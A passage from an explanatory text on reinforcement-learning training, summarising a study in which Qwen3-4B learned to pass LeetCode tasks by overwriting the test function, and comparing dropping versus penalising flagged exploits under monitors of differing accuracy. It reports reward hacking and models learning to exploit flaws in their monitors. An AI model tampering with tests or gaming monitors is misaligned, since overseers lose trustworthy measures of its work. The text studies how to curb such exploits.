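| Drop from the group | none | +3.74 | −0.27 |
| Reject, reward 0 | −0.26 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| Penalise, reward −1 | −2.83 | +2.83 | 0 |

If the doubtful proof is actually valid, dropping it wastes one success, while penalising it actively discourages a sound argument.

*Steering RL Training* compares dropping and penalising suspected exploits in a programming task with a deliberate loophole. Qwen3-4B was trained to solve LeetCode problems, but it could also earn the reward by overwriting the function that ran the tests. Without intervention, the model discovered this within about 100 steps in every run, and the trained models exploited the loophole 79% of the time. Monitors of varying accuracy flagged suspected exploits, which were then either dropped from training or given a penalty as large as the reward for a correct program. Each setting had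 three runs.

With a perfect monitor, penalties kept exploitation near zero, while dropping allowed 0.9%. Both methods produced models that programmed better than those trained without the loophole. When random mistakes reduced the monitor's accuracy to 90% or 70%, penalties still prevented more exploitation than dropping did, but they also reduced programming ability more.

Exploitation rose slowly even with perfect dropping. A dropped attempt has no advantage, so training never discourages it, while related habits can still earn rewards. For example, models kept overwriting the test function in programs that were correct anyway, which the monitor did not flag. A prover might similarly keep writing "it is easy to see" in valid proofs after training had dropped every flawed proof that used the phrase to cover a gap.

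Penalties did not always work better with a more accurate monitor. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activations was right 80% of the time, yet penalties based on it reduced exploitation to zero. With the monitor that had 90% accuracy and random mistakes, exploitation averaged 15%, and the model learned the exploit in one of three runs. The classifier may have detected early signs of exploitation, which would make some of its apparent mistakes useful. Some models also learned to exploit flaws in the monitors, so a monitor used in training needs the same regular audits as the grader.
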